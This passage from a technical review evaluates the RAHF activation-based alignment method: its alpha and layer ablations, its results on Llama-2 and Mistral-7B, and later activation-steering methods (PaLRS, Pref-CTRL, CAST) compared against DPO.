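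The order of the two RAHF variants changed as well. Dual led on every automatic measure in 2023, but in 2024 SCIT leads on AlpacaEval, the Open LLM Leaderboard and ToxiGen, and Dual only on MT-Bench. In discussing the choice of layers, Liu and colleagues point out that Dual's two models represent the same text differently. Some of Dual's difference vector could therefore be unrelated to preferences. But Dual also used two models when it led in 2023, so this cannot explain the change by itself. SCIT's new loss is a more plausible reason, since it changes what the model learns before RAHF extracts the difference vector. The gap on AlpacaEval is only about four instructions out of 805 and may be chance, but the gap on ToxiGen is 156 sentences out of 940, which is far too large to be chance.

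## Ablations, the Mistral-7B test and later work

RAHF's 2024 lead over DPO comes from a single configuration, with alpha set to 5 and the shift applied to the middle layers. Liu and colleagues ran ablations to see how much the results depend on these choices. An ablation changes or removes one part of a method and keeps the rest fixed.

### Strength

The RAHF ablation covers three values of alpha in the middle layers and three groups of layers at alpha 5. The middle layers at alpha 5 belong to both sets, so each variant has five configurations. Each group consists of every second layer in its range, again assuming that the range excludes its stop value. The table gives the configurations' win rates on AlpacaEval, where DPO scored 83.68 and Preferred-SFT 73.48.

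| Alpha | Layers | RAHF-Dual (%) | RAHF-SCIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 18 | 73.74 | 70.28 |
| 5 | 10 to 18 | 86.98 | 87.44 |
| 10 | 10 to 18 | 70.67 | 67.50 |
| 5 | 2 to 10 | 58.32 | 62.40 |
| 5 | 20 to 28 | 26.93 | 76.25 |

RAHF beats DPO only at alpha 5 in the middle layers. At alpha 1, RAHF-Dual matches Preferred-SFT, and at alpha 10 both variants score below it. The best configuration leads the next best by at least 11 points, or about 90 of the 805 instructions, so the choice of instructions can't explain the gap.

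Liu and colleagues expected this rise and fall, arguing that a small alpha changes the model too little, while a large one disrupts its original activations and damages its writing. This is plausible, since a shift of ten times the difference vector may give the later layers inputs unlike any they have learned to process. But three values are too few to show whether RAHF does equally well anywhere from 3 to 8 or only close to 5.

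The results on the Open LLM Leaderboard are less clear. Dual's average rises slightly and then falls (56.10, 56.58 and 55.65 for the three values of alpha), but SCIT's is highest at alpha 10 (55.78, 57.27 and 57.72). Only Dual's results therefore support Liu and colleagues' claim that these tests confirm the pattern. In most of the tests a model chooses between given answers, whereas in AlpacaEval it writes its own, and too strong a shift could ruin a model's writing without much affecting its choices.

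GSM8K, the school mathematics test, does require writing. Dual's score fell from 15.16% at alpha 5 to 9.25% at alpha 10, or from 200 to 122 correct answers out of 1,319. SCIT fits the explanation less well. Its GSM8K score rose slightly over the same range, from 16.60% to 17.13%, although its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 20 points.

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to expect side effects. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. A change meant for one concept can then alter others and make the model less capable.

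### Layers

Dual wins only 26.93% of the time with the late layers, less than any method in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that activation differences grow with depth, so the same alpha of 5 changes the late layers more than the middle ones. Dual's two models also represent the same text differently, which adds to the shift. SCIT uses one model, and its win rate drops much less.

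If this is right, the layer ablation partly retests strength. A fairer test would have adjusted alpha for each group of layers, and the late layers might then have done well. An alpha of 5 may instead be too weak for the early layers, because their differences are smaller. Without an AlpacaEval score for the untrained base model, one can't tell whether shifting the early layers helped or did harm.

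Some evidence suggests that late layers can work. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes PaLRS, a method that adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer. PaLRS rescales the vector to the typical size of that layer's activations, so the strength no longer depends on depth. In the three 32-layer models they tested, the best configurations all used a layer between 23 and 28, roughly where RAHF-Dual failed. PaLRS differs from RAHF in other ways, and La Cava and Tagarelli used it only to improve mathematics and coding. Still, their results make Liu and colleagues' point about strength more convincing than their view that layers near the top are too specific to the task.

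### Were the settings chosen on the test set?

Liu and colleagues ran these ablations on AlpacaEval, the benchmark where RAHF leads DPO most clearly. If they had tried five configurations there and reported the best one, the comparison would be biased towards RAHF, especially as they published no similar search for DPO.

The choices of alpha and layers can't have come from the 2024 ablation. The December 2023 version already used the same values, which came from Zou and colleagues, and its experiments didn't include AlpacaEval.

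The reply doesn't address two changes that Liu and colleagues made to Dual in 2024. They added a 64-token limit to avoid a drop in performance, and the ablations don't show how much it contributes. They also lowered the learning rate for the last step from 0.0003 to 0.000009. A lower rate can leave the adapter further from its target, so an alpha of 5 may not produce the same shift as in 2023. Neither change is evidence of tuning on the test set, since a new base model and new data could easily require both.

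RAHF's sensitivity to its settings is a bigger practical problem than how those settings were found. Anyone who applies RAHF to a different model may have to search for settings that work, and a bad combination can do worse than plain fine-tuning. DPO also has settings to tune, and a search over them might have closed the three or four points by which it trails RAHF.

### What the preference data add

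In December 2023, LORRA had done as well as RAHF-SCIT without any preference data. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 and added LORRA-Pref, which appears to be LORRA applied to the Preferred-SFT model. These are the MT-Bench scores over both turns:

| Method | Responses used to learn preferences | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LORRA | none | 4.407 |
| Preferred-SFT | preferred | 4.772 |
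| LORRA-Pref | preferred | 5.219 |
| RAHF-SCIT | preferred and dispreferred | 5.506 |
| RAHF-Dual | preferred and dispreferred | 5.736 |

This time LORRA comes last, even behind HIR. The result supports Liu and colleagues' claim that a model needs preference training before its activations are much use. It doesn't invalidate the 2023 result, because the starting model had changed. LORRA can only amplify what the starting model already does, and there was probably less to amplify in a model trained on Helpful and Harmless responses instead of Alpaca's answers. The need for preference training may depend on how good the starting model is.

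The comparison with LORRA-Pref is more informative. LORRA-Pref scores 0.812 above LORRA, about three quarters of the gap between LORRA and SCIT. Most of SCIT's gain over LORRA could therefore come from seeing good responses, with the contrast between good and bad ones adding little. SCIT's remaining lead of 0.287 could well be chance, since it amounts to 46 points in total over 160 graded answers and SCIT is ahead in only five of the eight categories.

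Dual's results are stronger evidence for using the dispreferred responses. It scores 0.517 points higher than LORRA-Pref and leads in every category except extraction, which tests whether a model can pull information out of a text. But half a point on an 80-question benchmark is only moderate evidence, and Liu and colleagues ran each method once, as far as the published scores show.

The gap between LORRA-Pref and Preferred-SFT is 0.447. If LORRA-Pref did start from the Preferred-SFT model, shifting the activations helps even when the model has never seen a dispreferred response. Part of RAHF's benefit would then come from amplifying the "good assistant" instruction, as the 2023 results suggested.

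### Mistral-7B

Most of the results so far rest on Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral AI, with three of the methods:

| Method | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench, both turns | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-Dual | 94.19 | 6.06 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| DPO | 91.63 | 5.18 | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Preferred-SFT | 87.24 | 5.14 | 5.44 | 4.83 |

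Dual leads DPO by 2.56 points on AlpacaEval, or about 21 instructions. By the same calculation as for Llama-2, this is two standard errors, so chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Dual had a similar lead of 3.3 points on Llama-2, and the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

On MT-Bench, Dual leads DPO by 0.88 with Mistral-7B, compared with only 0.058 with Llama-2. Much of the larger lead is due to DPO's score, which fell from 5.678 with Llama-2 to 5.18 with Mistral-7B, even though its AlpacaEval win rate rose by eight points. With Mistral-7B, DPO barely improved on Preferred-SFT. Liu and colleagues say they kept the previous experimental setup, so they may have used DPO settings that suited Llama-2 better. Dual's own MT-Bench score rose by about 0.3 between the two models.

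This experiment supports the claim that RAHF-Dual can beat DPO on more than one model. It provides no evidence about RLHF or hindsight training, because it includes neither PPO nor HIR. It also leaves out SCIT and LORRA. Both base models have about 7 billion parameters, so how RAHF would perform on larger models is unknown.

It is also unclear which model the training started from. The paper mentions only Mistral-7B, but Liu and Wang's model card for the released version lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Mistral AI had already tuned to follow instructions. It is not established whether the model in the table also started from the Instruct version. If it did, part of the 94.19% is due to Mistral AI's own training, although the comparison with DPO would still be fair as long as all three methods started from the same model.

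In May 2024, the group submitted "Mistral-7B+RAHF-DUAL+LoRA" to AlpacaEval's public leaderboard and claimed the best result among the 7B models then listed. This is weaker evidence than the table. The leaderboard compares finished models with different starting points and training data, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that the alignment method is better. A listing also isn't an independent test, because Tatsu Lab, which runs the leaderboard, asks contributors to generate the answers and run the automatic judge themselves.

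### No outside replication

Liu and colleagues say in their reproducibility statement that a colleague re-ran the experiments. This internal check can catch coding errors and lucky runs, but it would probably repeat any unfairness in the choice of baselines, data splits or settings.

No outside group appears to have published a replication, although the training code is public. Later papers mostly cite RAHF as related work. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe it as a less resource-intensive alternative to RLHF. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that methods like RAHF have more limited steering effects than their own, but they did not test RAHF. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, mention RAHF by name but cite a paper on a different method, FairSteer.

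### Later activation methods against DPO

Three later studies compared activation-based alignment with DPO, but none of them tested PPO.

PaLRS has the most favourable results. It uses 100 preference pairs to compute the difference between the average activations for preferred and dispreferred responses. The resulting vector is added only while the model generates text, and the model's weights don't change. La Cava and Tagarelli tested PaLRS on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for coding. On GSM8K, it beat both DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, in four of the five models, by 2% to 29%. In the smallest model, it tied with SimPO. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, preparation took about 25 seconds with PaLRS and 2,444 seconds with DPO.

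However, the comparison favored PaLRS. La Cava and Tagarelli searched for its best token position, layer, strength and random sample of preference pairs, but for DPO they searched only over three data sizes. Their largest DPO run made one pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 39 updates, at a learning rate of 0.0000005. That is probably too little training to change a model much. The more reliable finding is that every model got worse when the shift was too strong, and that the point at which this began varied with the model and the task. RAHF's alpha ablation shows a similar sensitivity.

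DPO did better in the *Pref-CTRL* experiments, where it trained for 10,000 steps. Pref-CTRL trains a small separate network to estimate from a model's activations how good the response will be. While the model writes, the method repeatedly adjusts the activations to raise this estimate. Ashrafi and colleagues used two models and two datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and had three AI judges compare the responses with the human-preferred ones.

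DPO had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average over all 12 was 1.8 points higher. Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, which slightly overstates its performance, though many of the gaps are small for a test of 1,000 prompts. Pref-CTRL scored higher than DPO with the reward model on the Helpful and Harmless data. But its small network was trained using that same reward model, so the scores are biased towards it, much as the first reward model's scores were biased towards PPO in December 2023.

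Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, report more mixed results. They measure how much each part of a network helps or hinders the preferred behaviour by switching that part off. Then they train small changes to the activations of a few selected parts, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. The method, called CAST, has at most 16,384 trainable parameters and does not change the model's own weights. One version acts only while the model reads the prompt, and the other also acts while it writes.

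| Test and model | DPO | CAST, prompt only | CAST, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer appears, Llama-3-8B | 88.92 | 82.52 | 81.93 |
| Exact answer, Llama-3-8B | 43.99 | 64.65 | 0.00 |
| Correct answer appears, Qwen2-7B | 79.30 | 66.75 | 82.96 |
| Exact answer, Qwen2-7B | 3.86 | 24.95 | 16.31 |
| Summaries, GPT-J-6B | 62.11 | 52.83 | 61.72 |
| Summaries, LION-Llama-3-8B | 84.67 | 82.81 | 79.10 |

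The first four rows come from a test where the model must answer from a supplied text that conflicts with what it learned in training. The last two give win rates against human-written summaries. Zhang, Guo and colleagues call CAST "DPO-competitive", which is often true of the better of its two versions on each measure. Each version alone beats DPO on only two of the six measures, and neither beats it on summaries, the task closest to the open-ended writing in the RAHF experiments. The DPO models were existing public ones, so the training data and compute also differed.

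Their most interesting result for RAHF comes from combining CAST with DPO. They trained CAST on a model without preference training, moved it to the DPO model and adjusted only its strength. With the version of CAST that also acts while the model writes, GPT-J's win rate on summaries rose from 62.11% with DPO alone to 68.55%. DPO seems to leave something for activation methods to correct. In Llama-3-8B, 11 of the 32 attention layers still worked against the preferred answer on average after DPO training. Liu and colleagues tested RAHF only as an alternative to DPO, so it is still unknown whether RAHF would also improve a DPO-trained model.
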